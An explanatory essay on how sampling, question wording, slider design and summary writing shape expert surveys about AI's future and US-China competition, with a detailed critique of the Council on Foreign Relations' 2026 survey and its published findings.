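# Expert surveys on the future of AI and US-China competition: how question framing shapes the answers

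## How an expert survey turns judgments into numbers

In an expert survey, an organisation puts the same questions to people who know a subject well and publishes a count or an average of their replies. Think tanks, universities and research groups run such surveys to learn about things nobody can yet measure, such as the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Over the past decade they have asked when machines will outperform human workers, how many countries and companies will be able to build the most capable systems of the day (frontier AI), and whether the United States or China will lead. Readers mostly see the results as single percentages. For example, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, written by Brandt and Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, reports that 54 percent of respondents expect frontier AI to spread to dozens of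 states and other actors by 2035.

Five steps turn experts' opinions into a reported percentage. The organisers choose whom to invite, and some of those people reply. The question's wording and answer format (such as a slider, a list of options or a percentage) limit what they can express. The organisers then combine the replies, and someone describes the result in a sentence. Each step can change the reported result even if no expert's opinion changes.

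### One judgment, followed through

An invented example illustrates how large these movements can be. An institute wants to know whether Chinese developers will have a model as good as the best American one by the end of 2030. The field has 10,000 specialists, half engineers and half foreign policy analysts. Sixty percent of the engineers and 40 percent of the analysts think a Chinese match is more likely than not, so the field splits evenly. One of the analysts puts the chance at 55 percent.

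The institute has no list of the whole field, so it writes to the 500 people on its own mailing list, including the analyst. Analysts make up 400 of the 500. If everyone answered, 60 engineers and 160 analysts would lean towards yes. That is 44 percent, six points below the true figure, and the difference is due entirely to who is on the mailing list.

Most people ignore questionnaires, and those who expect a dramatic change may be more likely to reply. Suppose that 30 percent of those who lean towards yes reply, and 15 percent of the rest. The institute then has 66 replies from the first group and 42 from the second, for a total of 108. Its response rate, the share of invited people who answer, is about 22 percent. The share who lean towards yes is 61 percent among those who replied, compared with 44 percent among everyone invited.

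These are the beliefs of the 108 people who replied:

| Chance of a Chinese match by the end of 2030 | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 30 |
| 45 percent | 12 |
| 55 percent | 30 |
| 70 percent | 36 |

If the institute offers only "yes" and "no", the analyst ticks "yes", as do people who are much surer than she is. If it adds "about as likely as not", she chooses that, and so does everyone else who puts the chance at 45 or 55 percent. "Likely" now gets 36 replies, or 33 percent, and the middle option becomes the most popular answer. Organisers can choose from many formats, and the questionnaire for CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* uses sliders, five-point scales, lists of options and rankings. The wording matters too, because "as good as" could refer to scores on a public test or to success with paying customers, and the analyst might give a different chance for each.

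If the institute instead asks for percentages and collects the figures in the table, it still has to combine them. The thirty sceptics who answered 10 percent pull the mean down to 46 percent. The median, or middle value, is 55 percent, and 61 percent of respondents gave a figure above 50 percent.

The press office can therefore write "Experts see less than even odds of China catching up" or "Six in ten experts expect China to catch up", and either would accurately describe the same 108 replies. In both headlines, "experts" refers to people on one institute's mailing list. The second headline also counts the analyst's 55 percent as a plain expectation that China will catch up.

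### A share of experts is not a probability

A survey can report the share of experts who expect X ("54 percent of experts expect X") or how likely experts think X is ("experts give X a 54 percent chance"). The two sound alike and readers often confuse them, but the numbers can differ widely.

If ten respondents each give an event a 55 percent chance, all ten think it more likely than not and so "expect" it. A newspaper could truthfully report that 100 percent of experts expect the event, even though each sees a 45 percent chance that it will not happen. If it doesn't happen, the newspaper could report that every expert was wrong, although none had said anything stronger than "slightly more likely than not". If all ten had answered 45 percent instead, that ten-point change would have cut the share who expect the event from 100 percent to zero.

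The share of respondents who expect an outcome is a poor guide to the average probability they assign to it. Suppose that "expect" means a chance above 50 percent, and that 54 of 100 respondents expect X. The average could then be anywhere from about 27 percent to 77 percent. It is lowest if those 54 are barely above 50 percent and the other 46 see no chance at all, and highest if the 54 are certain and the other 46 are at exactly 50 percent.

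An average can also hide disagreement. Ten people who all say 50 percent produce the same average as five who say zero and five who say 100, though the first group is unsure and the second disagrees. A careful publication reports the full spread of answers, as in the table above, so readers can work out both figures.

### Two kinds of framing effect

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or presented, while its subject stays the same. Druckman (2001), in *Implications of Framing Effects*, observed that so many fields used "frame" and "framing" that the words mostly lacked a precise and consistent definition. Still, it has proved useful to distinguish equivalence frames from emphasis frames, as Brugman (2025) does in the encyclopedia entry *Equivalence and emphasis frames*.

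Equivalence frames are logically equivalent wordings that draw different answers. In problems about risky choices, people tend to prefer the safe option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and to gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. The same effect can occur in a forecasting survey. The institute could, for example, ask half of its respondents how likely Chinese developers are to match the best American model by the end of 2030, and ask the other half how likely those developers are to fail to do so. The two probabilities must add up to 100 percent. If both halves answer 46 percent on average, the chance of a match is 46 percent under the first wording and 54 percent under the second, a difference that no fact about China or AI could justify.

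Emphasis frames stress different considerations. One version of the question might begin "Given the American lead in advanced chips", and another "Given the growth of China's electricity supply". A gap between the answers is harder to interpret here, because the opening words may remind respondents of something that deserves weight or distract them from other relevant facts. Either way, the gap shows that respondents' views were not firm, since a single clause changed their answers.

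To test whether a question's wording affects the answers, organisers can run a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly divide the respondents into halves and give each half a different version. Random assignment should make the halves much alike, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the wording. Comparing two separate surveys with different wordings is less conclusive, because the respondents and dates usually differ too. With 54 people in each half, however, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 19 points between two shares near 50 percent, so a split-sample experiment with a hundred experts will detect only the largest framing effects.

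### What a margin of error leaves out

The institute's 500 contacts are a convenience sample, a group chosen because its members were easy to reach, such as the members of an organisation. In a probability sample, researchers instead pick people at random from a list that covers all or almost all of the population, such as a list of every residential address (American Association for Public Opinion Research [AAPOR], 2022). Nobody keeps such a list of AI experts, and specialists would disagree about who belongs on it. Organisers can draw at random from a narrower group, such as everyone who published at a particular conference, but their results then describe only that group.

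News reports often give a margin of error for a poll. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of replies. For the invented survey, with a share of 61 percent and 108 replies, the margin is about 9 points, which gives a range of 52 to 70 percent. The true figure for the field was 50 percent, which is outside that range. The formula does not account for who was invited or who did not reply. If the institute invited ten times as many people, with the same mix of professions and the same habits of reply, the margin would shrink to 3 points and the range to 58 to 64 percent, making the institute more confident in the same wrong figure.

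The *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, from the pollsters' professional association, says that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in or self-identified sample "is misleading", a verdict the pollster Gary Langer quoted at AAPOR's conference in May 2026 (Langer (2026)). AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) lets researchers who use a non-probability sample give a measure of precision only if they describe in detail the statistical model behind it. Otherwise they must state that they are giving none and say how the sampling method may affect their conclusions. They must also publish the exact wording of each question they report, along with any preceding text that could have influenced the answers.

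A low response rate is a warning sign of bias but does not prove it. Bias arises when the people who reply hold different opinions from the people who do not. If both camps on the mailing list had replied at the same rate, however low, the institute could have expected a result near 44 percent. *The Accuracy of Measurements* compared US surveys on 50 measures with known benchmarks and found that probability samples were the most accurate, even after response rates had fallen substantially, and that samples from opt-in internet panels were the least accurate. Researchers could establish this because they had benchmarks, but there will be no benchmark for a 2030 forecast until 2030.

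Without a benchmark, one can still estimate how large the error could be. In the invented survey, 392 of the 500 people did not reply. If all of them leaned towards no, 13 percent of the mailing list would lean towards yes; if all of them leaned towards yes, the share would be 92 percent. Dominitz and Manski (2024), writing about election polls, propose that pollsters report a "total margin of error" that accounts for such possibilities. The mean squared error is the sampling variance plus the square of the bias, and they base their margin on the square root of its largest possible value. In the invented survey, the bias is 11 points and the standard error from sampling is just under 5, so the root of the mean squared error is about 12 points. Ten times as many replies would reduce that only to about 11.

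### Who is ahead depends on the measure

Rewording a question can also change its subject, in which case the difference in answers is not a framing effect. "Is China ahead in models?" and "Is China ahead in chips?" are separate questions, and a general question about who is ahead in AI leaves respondents to choose which of the two to answer.

In late 2026 American developers had the best models, but the size of their lead depends on the unit of measurement. On 23 October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The state newspaper China Daily reported a difference of around 3 percent between the two countries' top models in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*,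 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated the American lead at six to nine months. The gap is much larger in chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers about 0.76 times the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 deliver about 2.5 times, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Nvidia also makes far more chips, so Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine times. The ratio falls to little more than two to one when Everlyn, Patel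 and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, compare the power capacity of data centres in general, with 56 gigawatts in the United States and just over 24 in China. China leads in electricity supply, which Yew and Wen (2026) treat as its one advantage in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.

Two respondents could accept all of these figures and still disagree about who is ahead, because one is thinking of chips and the other of power stations. If the organisers do not name a measure, they combine answers to different questions, and a larger sample or higher response rate will not fix that.

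## The Council on Foreign Relations survey of 2026: its questions and respondents

Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, CFR collected 362 responses to a questionnaire about AI and the international order in 2035. Brandt and Segal published the results on 30 July. The questionnaire has four sections, which CFR expected to take ten to twelve minutes. Respondents first made two forecasts with sliders and ranked four possible worlds by their effect on stability. They then judged how various events would change their forecasts, answered fourteen policy questions and could choose to describe themselves. Brandt and Segal count 237 responses that addressed all the sections and 119 that addressed only the first two, so about a third of the respondents gave no view on the policy questions.

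CFR recruited respondents by emailing its individual and corporate members and the members of the Council of Councils, a CFR-run group of foreign policy institutes from around the world. Brandt and Segal do not report how many people received the email, so nobody outside CFR can calculate the response rate. According to CFR's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the organisation had 5,519 individual members in June 2026, more than a hundred member companies and 27 partner institutes. If every individual member received an invitation, 362 replies would mean a response rate below 7 percent. If CFR invited only a thousand people who know something about AI, the rate would be 36 percent.

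AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists facts that researchers should publish with any survey, including the number of replies from each source of respondents. CFR gives only a single total, so readers cannot tell how many replies came from companies or from institutes abroad. Brandt and Segal are otherwise careful. They print no margin of error, and they say that the survey captured expert expectations "rather than a statistically representative sample of the broader population". But few readers would have taken CFR's members for the general public, and the caveat does not address the harder question of whether those members represent experts on AI and foreign policy.

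### The two sliders

The two forecasts are the heart of the survey. For each one, respondents moved a handle along a scale from 0 to 100 and then rated their confidence on five steps from "not confident" to "extremely confident". In outline, CFR labelled the ends as follows:

| Slider | Label at 0 | Label at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI capabilities | Highly concentrated: only "2-3 actors" can build frontier systems | Widely distributed: "dozens of actors" can develop frontier AI, each with "independent" capacity |
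| International AI governance | Fully coherent: every major country follows the same rules, and there are means of enforcing them | Fully fragmented: the major countries each run a rival framework |

Brandt and Segal report a mean of 32 and a median of 29 for governance, and they describe scores below 50 as low coherence. On the slider that respondents saw, higher scores meant more fragmentation, so Brandt and Segal must have reversed the scale to make 100 stand for full coherence. The original answers had a mean of 68 and a median of 71, well towards the fragmented end. A reader who applied the questionnaire's labels to the published mean would wrongly conclude that experts expect fairly coherent governance.

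The starting position of a slider's handle can also affect the answers. *Where Should I Start?*, a study of four web survey experiments with 490 to 3,744 respondents each, found that on 101-point scales like CFR's, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started there. CFR appears to have used SurveyMonkey, because links in the questionnaire file lead to a server of Momentive, the company's former name. According to SurveyMonkey's *Slider Question*, its software records nothing until the respondent moves the handle, clicks on the track or types a number. Ignoring the slider therefore doesn't record the starting position as an answer, though that position may still attract people who do answer. CFR has not said where its handles started.

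### What counts as a frontier actor

The labels on the capability slider refer to "actors", which could be companies or countries. Segal uses both units in *The AI Balance of Power*. He calls the AI world "bipolar", with the United States and China dominant, and later names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of innovation. Counting countries gives two actors, and counting those companies gives three, none of them Chinese. Both counts fit the label at the concentrated end today, but the choice of unit could matter a lot by 2035 if each country had several leading companies.

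Other parts of the survey do not make clear whether the slider covers only countries or also companies. A later policy question offers "U.S.–China duopoly with several near-peer state competitors" as one possible landscape, which suggests countries. In the published results, Brandt and Segal describe the far end of the slider as diffusion to dozens of "states and nonstate actors", which includes companies. Respondents did not have that description when they answered.

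A second gap lies in the middle of the scale. The labels describe worlds with two or three actors and worlds with dozens, so respondents have to decide for themselves where five or ten would go. Suppose that three actors belong at 0 and 24 at 100, since two dozen is the smallest number that "dozens" can mean. One respondent might move the handle the same distance for every additional actor, which gives *n* actors a score of 100 × (*n* − 3)/21. Another might move it a third of the way for each doubling, from 3 to 6 to 12 to 24, which gives a score of 100 × log₂(*n*/3)/3. With five actors, the two methods give 10 and 25. With ten, they give 33 and 58, which are on opposite sides of the midpoint.

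In a later question, CFR describes "5+ actors at or near the frontier" as "genuine multipolarity". A respondent with that description in mind might place five actors well towards the distributed end, although both formulas put them far into the other half.

The meaning of "frontier" is also open to interpretation. CFR told respondents to think of the leading edge of what is technically possible at the time, "a moving target, not today's benchmark", so a developer that in 2035 can only match the best models of 2026 clearly doesn't qualify. But respondents still had to decide how far behind the leader a developer could be and still count. Few developers can be at the leading edge, so capability will be concentrated almost by definition if only the very best models count. Many more developers could qualify if a model a year behind is close enough.

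The word "independent" appears only in the label at the distributed end. It could exclude a French company that trains its own models on American chips, or it could exclude only companies that adapt another company's model. In the section on events, CFR describes a coalition that trains models "independently of U.S.- and China-aligned technology ecosystems", a strict standard that hardly any developer outside those two countries would meet.

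### One imagined 2035, scored six ways

A hypothetical scenario shows how much these choices matter. In 2035, two American companies and one Chinese company have the best models, a few weeks apart. Six more companies (three American, two Chinese and one French) are less than a year behind. Another 30 organisations in 15 other countries train their own models from scratch and are about two years behind.

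If all 362 respondents foresaw exactly this world, the score each chose would depend on what they counted and how they spaced the points on the scale. The table gives these scores.

| What the respondent counts | Number | Score with equal steps | Score with doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a developer at the very front | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies at the very front | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Countries with a developer less than a year behind | 3 | 0 | 0 |
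| Companies less than a year behind | 9 | 29 | 53 |
| Countries with a developer about two years behind or better | 18 | 71 | 86 |
| Organisations about two years behind or better | 39 | 100 | 100 |

Although everyone expects the same future, their answers range from one end of the scale to the other, and most are at or near the ends. The exception is the nine companies, where the spacing alone determines whether the respondent appears to expect concentration or diffusion.

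The size of the spread depends on how far the other companies trail the leaders. If two companies were five years ahead of everybody else in 2035, every row would give a count of one or two, and all the respondents would choose 0. The ambiguity matters if there are a few leaders and many followers at various distances behind them. Many respondents could have had such a future in mind, since it resembles the present, in which Chinese developers are some months behind the best American models.

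The governance slider has a milder form of the same problem. Its coherent end combines three conditions: all major countries take part, they share the same rules, and somebody enforces them. Respondents had to decide for themselves where to put a world in which every major country signs common rules that nobody enforces, or one in which the countries pass similar laws without any agreement. Full coherence is also such a high standard that scores near that end are unlikely, whatever respondents think of present trends.

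### Two clusters and their possible causes

The respondents largely agreed on governance. More than 80 percent scored coherence below 50, and 52 percent scored it below 30. Brandt and Segal describe one broad cluster with a modest tail towards higher coherence.

Brandt and Segal report that respondents were divided on capabilities, with 46 percent expecting concentration and 54 percent expecting diffusion. Answers clustered towards each end of the scale, and only 10 percent fell between 40 and 60. If the percentages refer to all 362 responses, about 195 people expected diffusion and 167 expected concentration. The majority would have reversed if 15 people had changed sides, and about 36 were close to the midpoint. Even in a simple random sample of this size, a result of 54 percent would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so it would not rule out an even split.

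The two clusters suggest that the respondents hold distinct views rather than being scattered around a common one. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal attribute the clusters to a disagreement about scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add size, data and computing power. They say one group expects those laws to hold, so that better models will keep needing more computing power and few developers will be able to afford it. The other group expects new algorithms, chips or other breakthroughs to make frontier models smaller and cheaper, so that many more developers can build them.

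This is a plausible account of why informed people might disagree, but none of CFR's questions mentions scaling laws or the future cost of training. Respondents could explain their answers in optional text boxes, but Brandt and Segal do not quote any comments that support this account.

The account also depends on how respondents understood the frontier. If training becomes cheaper, the richest companies can spend the same money on a much better model and move the frontier out of reach again. Cheaper training leads to dozens of frontier developers only if extra spending stops bringing much improvement, or if a model somewhat behind the best still counts as frontier. So even a respondent whose answer comes from a belief about technology may have placed the slider where she did partly because she defined the frontier broadly.

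In the full results, though not in the shorter article, Brandt and Segal themselves say the split could also reflect "different understandings of what constitutes diffusion". Survey researchers have long known that people can interpret identical questions differently. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) noted that more concrete questions had helped only unevenly. They proposed having respondents rate both themselves and short descriptions of hypothetical people on the same scale, which reveals how each respondent uses it. CFR could have done something similar by having respondents place two or three invented worlds on the slider before making a forecast.

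The two clusters of answers could also come from uncertainty within each respondent. Suppose an expert sees an even chance of two frontier developers or forty, and almost no chance of a number in between. The middle of the slider would then represent an outcome she doesn't expect, so her best choice is to pick an end and report low confidence. A few hundred experts like her would produce two clusters even if they all held the same view. Brandt and Segal report that respondents showed "a high degree of epistemic humility", which fits this explanation but also fits people who disagree and know they may be wrong.

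The slider's design is less likely to have caused the split on capabilities. The governance slider also had labels only at its ends, and the same people used it minutes later without splitting into two groups. The split probably came from the subject or from the words "actors" and "frontier".

CFR already has data that would help separate the explanations. In one policy question, respondents chose the most likely landscape for 2035 from a list that included two kinds of US-China duopoly, dominance by either country, and "genuine multipolarity". A respondent who set the capability slider at 90 and later picked a duopoly was probably counting companies or distant followers on the slider and countries in the list. If many people gave that pair of answers, much of the split would come from differing definitions. If nearly everyone above 50 picked multipolarity, the split would more likely be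 a real disagreement about the world. The written results do not include this comparison. It would cover only the two-thirds of respondents who reached the policy questions, but that is enough to detect a sizable pattern.

### Four worlds with names

After the sliders, respondents ranked four combinations of capability and governance from the most stabilising for the international order to the most destabilising. CFR gave each one a name as well as a description:

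| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated capability | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| Diffused capability | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

CFR was more careful with "stability" than with "actors". It explained in a note that stability concerned the likelihood of great power conflict, crisis and systemic disruption, not the survival of the present order.

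The names of the worlds may also have influenced how respondents ranked them. The two worlds with fragmented governance have names that suggest trouble ("contested" and "fragmented"), while the two with coherent governance have names that sound like things most people would want ("regulated" and "inclusive"). A respondent who thinks that shared rules keep the peace would put Regulated Bipolarity and Inclusive Governance in the top two places, but so would someone who skimmed the descriptions and reacted to the adjectives. Readers cannot tell from the ranking which reason a respondent had.

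The nouns bring in further ideas. "Bipolarity" and "multipolarity" are standard terms in international relations, and scholars have argued for decades over which is more peaceful. Almost three-quarters of the respondents who described themselves claimed good knowledge of that field, so many will have had a view on the question long before they thought about AI. The terms also describe relations between countries, which nudges respondents towards reading "actors" as countries. "Hegemony" usually means the dominance of a single power, but the slider's concentrated end has two or three. "Inclusive Governance" contains no word for the distribution of power. "Inclusive" also does not mean "coherent", since a few powerful states could write and enforce common rules without consulting anyone else.

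In the terms of the previous section, the names are emphasis frames, because they draw attention to some features of the four worlds that the descriptions define. Research on scenario planning, in which organisations prepare for several imagined futures, gives indirect reason to expect the names to affect the rankings. Crawford gathered data in nine studies over six years and on three continents, and found robust differences in how people thought about scenarios depending on what they had encountered beforehand, an effect known as priming. She studied planning exercises, not the ranking of named worlds in a questionnaire, so her findings make an effect credible here but do not show how large it would be.

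CFR could have measured the effect of the worlds' names with a split-sample experiment. Half of the respondents would have seen the names, and the other half only labels such as "World A: concentrated capability, fragmented governance". With about 180 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points in the share who put a given world first, so the experiment could have detected a moderately large effect.

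The damage may be limited, because the written results do not say how respondents ranked the four worlds, and no widely quoted percentage depends on the ranking. But the names could still have affected the slider answers. The ranking is in the same section of the questionnaire and appears to have been on the same screen, so a respondent who read ahead could see "Fragmented Multipolarity" and "Inclusive Governance" before moving either slider.

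### Who answered

Only 232 of the 362 respondents (64 percent) gave any information about themselves. Brandt and Segal report that 84 percent of these 232 gave North America as their main base and 5 percent gave Europe. Another 3 percent, about seven people, chose East Asia and the Pacific, a category that covers Japan, South Korea and Australia as well as China. South and Southeast Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, Sub-Saharan Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean each accounted for less than 1 percent, or at most two people.

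CFR's membership rules make such a result almost inevitable. CFR admits only US citizens and permanent residents who have applied for citizenship. Candidates need a nominating letter from a current member and supporting letters from three or four other people, and the board of directors elects new members. People in other countries could take part mainly through the partner institutes or a member company. As a result, nearly all the respondents with a known location live in the United States, although several of the survey's questions concern the balance between the United States and China.

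They also know more about diplomacy than about machine learning. On a scale from 1 to 5, 39 percent rated their familiarity with technical developments in AI at 4 or 5, compared with 73 percent for international relations or global governance. Another 34 percent chose 3 for AI, and 27 percent chose 1 or 2. These are self-ratings, and some people are more modest than others. The respondents' professions show a similar pattern, with 28 percent working mainly in international relations or security studies and 17 percent in AI or computer science research. By sector, 10 percent work for AI labs or infrastructure companies.

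This mixture suits some questions better than others. Specialists in international relations have relevant knowledge about whether governments will agree on common rules, and the respondents largely agreed on that question. The number of developers able to build frontier systems depends much more on training costs and chip supply. If the split on capabilities comes from a disagreement about scaling laws, as Brandt and Segal suggest, many of those who disagreed rated their own knowledge of the subject as only moderate or limited. CFR could check how much this matters by comparing the forecasts of respondents who rated themselves 4 or 5 with everyone else's. Brandt and Segal publish a comparison by age but not by self-rated knowledge.

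### Without the oldest respondents, the majority changes sides

Of the 231 people who answered the question about age, 41 percent were 65 or older and 1 percent were under 35. Brandt and Segal report what share of each of the three larger age groups expects concentration. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from those shares and rounded.

| Age group | Respondents | Expect concentration | Number of people |
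|---|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% | 40 |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% | 34 |
| 65 or older | 95 | 32% | 30 |
| All three groups | 224 | 46% | 104 |
| The two younger groups | 129 | 57% | 74 |

The three age groups combined give the survey's overall result, with 46 percent expecting concentration and 54 percent diffusion. Without the respondents aged 65 or over, 57 percent expect concentration and 43 percent diffusion. The published majority for diffusion therefore depends on the oldest group, which is large and leans strongly toward diffusion, and a survey sent to a different mailing list could have found the opposite majority.

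The mix of ages would not have to change much for the majority to expect concentration. People aged 65 or over make up 42 percent of the table, and a share below about 29 percent would be enough if each age group kept its opinions. Pollsters often adjust for an imbalance by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this requires a known population, and nobody knows the ages of all the experts on AI and foreign policy. AAPOR asks researchers to explain their weighting or say that they used none, and Brandt and Segal do not mention weighting.

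The age figures are uncertain because the groups are small. CFR did not use random sampling, but simple random samples of the same size would have margins of error of about 12 points for each of the two younger groups and 9 for the oldest. The results for respondents aged 35 to 49 and those aged 50 to 64 are therefore too close to tell apart. On the same assumption, the range for the 129 respondents under 65 together would be roughly 49 to 66 percent. That range includes an even split, so the survey does not establish that most experts under 65 expect concentration. The 26-point gap between them and the oldest respondents is more certain, with a range of about 13 to 38 points.

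People who skipped the question about age do not seem to have answered the question about concentration differently. If 46 percent of all 362 respondents expect concentration, that is about 167 people, and the table includes 104 of them. The other 63 are among the 138 respondents who are under 35 or of unknown age, which is also about 46 percent of that group.

It is unclear why the oldest respondents differ so much. They may know less about the economics of training large models, or they may remember earlier technologies, such as computers, that began with a few owners and spread widely. They may also have read "actors" or "frontier" more loosely than their younger colleagues. Brandt and Segal do not say whether age was correlated with technical knowledge, profession or sector, any of which could explain part of the gap.

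## How the Council's published findings differ from what it asked

Most readers will know the survey from one of two texts that Brandt and Segal published on CFR's website. The results page covers the questions in order and ends with notes on the respondents and the scales. The takeaways article is a short summary with headings such as "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing". CFR also published the questionnaire and explained how it coded the slider answers, so outsiders can check each finding against the question asked.

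On the results page, Brandt and Segal mostly stay close to the questions. In the takeaways article, they more often drop a condition or a date, which changes the meaning of some findings. The article also opens with "three hundred fifty" experts, although only about 237 people answered the policy questions. When Brandt and Segal write that 64 percent of experts hold some view on policy, a reader would calculate 224 people from the 350, but the actual number is roughly 150.

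### Eight developers or nine

According to Brandt and Segal, 54 percent of respondents predict that frontier AI will spread to "dozens of states and nonstate actors". "Dozens" was the label at the far end of the slider, but the 54 percent include everyone who placed the handle anywhere on that half. On the results page, Brandt and Segal likewise count the 46 percent on the other half as expecting continued concentration. They define that as two or three actors, which was the label at the opposite end.

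A respondent might read the slider as running from 3 developers at 0 to 24 at 100, with each doubling taking up the same distance. If she expects eight frontier developers in 2035, she chooses 47 and CFR counts her among those who foresee two or three, but if she expects nine, she chooses 53 and CFR counts her among those who foresee dozens.

One published figure suggests that many answers were not near either end of the scale. Brandt and Segal report a median of 67 for respondents aged 35 to 49, the age group most inclined to expect concentration, on a scale where high scores mean concentration. Respondents saw a slider that ran the other way, so their median on it was 33. That score means six developers if equal distances on the slider represent doublings, and ten if they represent equal increases. It could also come from someone torn between a few developers and many. The median respondent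 in this group did not clearly predict two or three developers under any of these readings.

In the takeaways article, Brandt and Segal add that few experts "land between those options", citing the fact that only 10 percent of scores fell between 40 and 60. An even spread of answers would have put about 21 percent there, so relatively few respondents did choose the middle. But a score of 30 or 70 is also between the two labels, and neither text gives the share of respondents close to 0 or 100. The data support the more modest claim that 54 percent of respondents placed the world of 2035 nearer to dozens of frontier developers than to two or three.

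### How an accident became the likeliest trigger

The second part of CFR's questionnaire consists almost entirely of conditional questions, which are about what would follow if an event happened, not how likely the event is. CFR listed seven events and asked respondents how much each would shift their two estimates "if it occurred within the next three years". The events included a lab's nationalisation, mass protests against AI, a binding treaty, and a serious accident or security incident.

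More than 70 percent of respondents said that an accident would make governance more coherent. In the takeaways article, Brandt and Segal write that these respondents consider a serious accident "the most likely trigger for change". But nobody had estimated how likely an accident was or compared its likelihood with that of the other events.

Large effects and high probabilities often do not go together. An expert might see a 5 percent chance of a serious accident within three years that would transform international rules, and a 60 percent chance of mass protests that would bring those rules slightly closer together. In CFR's grid she would rate the accident higher, but if asked for the most likely trigger, she would name the protests.

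On the results page, Brandt and Segal give a single figure, "more than 70 percent", for the share of respondents who expected more coherent governance after an accident and after a binding treaty. The reasoning in the takeaways article would therefore support calling the treaty the most likely trigger about as well as the accident. The result for the accident is still more interesting, because a binding treaty makes governance more coherent almost by definition, whereas an accident could just as well lead countries to blame one another and act separately. Only 9 percent expected an accident to have minimal consequences for governance, which leaves up to a fifth who presumably expected more fragmentation.

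Taken literally, the question about shifts even penalises likely events. A respondent's present estimate already allows for the possibility that the event will happen. Let *p* be the chance she gives it, *E*₁ the score she would expect if it happened and *E*₀ the score if it did not. Her present estimate is then *pE*₁ + (1 − *p*)*E*₀, and the event would shift it by

*E*₁ − [*pE*₁ + (1 − *p*)*E*₀] = (1 − *p*)(*E*₁ − *E*₀).

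Suppose a respondent expects a coherence score of 50 if there is an accident and 30 if there isn't. If she gives the accident a 10 percent chance, her current estimate is 32, and an accident would raise it by 18 points. If she gives it a 90 percent chance, her estimate is 48, and an accident would raise it by only 2. Few respondents will have done this calculation, and many probably just considered how important each event would be, but neither way of answering yields a probability.

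Brandt and Segal combine the finding about accidents with the gloomy forecasts about governance and conclude that "things will get worse before they start to get better". That conclusion depends on the missing probability, because it holds only if an accident is likely, or at least more likely than other routes to common rules. Respondents who expect no serious accident could have given every answer that the article cites.

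The results page also makes smaller changes to the descriptions of the events. CFR specified an accident or security incident "with international repercussions", which itself suggests an international response. On the results page, Brandt and Segal describe it as an accident with consequences for national security or public safety, which could happen entirely within one country. Fifty-three percent of respondents expected "military conflict or acute crisis" between the United States and China to fragment governance. Brandt and Segal shorten this to a US-China conflict and explain the result by the likely effects of "any outright conflict". Some respondents may have been thinking of a standoff without fighting. Such a crisis can also lead rivals to negotiate, as when Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

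A shift towards concentration is also different from concentration. Brandt and Segal write that more than 60 percent thought the nationalisation of a leading lab "would lead to a concentration of capabilities", and that 43 percent thought the same of a binding treaty. These percentages include any respondent whose estimate would fall from 90 to 75 on the slider, although she would still expect frontier AI to be widely distributed. Brandt and Segal's phrase for the effect of a US-China conflict, "greater concentration", avoids this problem because it describes a shift.

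### A choice among four paths for the Global South

In the policy section, CFR asked respondents to name the likeliest mechanism if new paths of development open up for the Global South. They had to pick one of four answers, even if they thought that several factors would play a role:

- AI becomes a cheap general-purpose technology and lets poorer countries skip stages of development.
- Emerging economies play the major AI powers off against each other and win better terms.
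- Rich countries and leading labs deliberately share the benefits through aid, licensing or partnership.
- Countries in the Global South build substantial AI infrastructure of their own.

In the takeaways article, Brandt and Segal write that, according to 64 percent of respondents, meaningful benefits for the Global South "would require a fundamental shift in how AI is built", away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and computing power. None of the four answer options included such a shift. The 64 percent presumably chose the first option, about cheap access, which is the closest, but this is not stated in either text.

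AI can become cheap for its users without any change in how developers build it. A company could train a huge model in a huge data centre and sell access at a low price, because competition forces it to or because it spreads the cost over a billion customers. A respondent who expects this would choose the first answer, and the article would present her as someone who thinks developers must abandon large models.

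The word "require" goes further than the survey answers, because the mechanism respondents think most likely of four need not be necessary. A respondent might give cheap access a 40 percent chance of being the main route, bargaining between the AI powers 30 percent, homegrown infrastructure 20 percent and deliberate sharing 10 percent. She would tick cheap access while seeing a 60 percent chance that the main route will be something else. Yet Brandt and Segal also take the result as evidence that experts are sceptical of "new alliances or political strategy". To show scepticism, respondents would have to rate each mechanism separately. An answer for people who expect no new pathway would also help, since CFR made the question compulsory and offered no "other" option.

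### Who would drive a binding agreement

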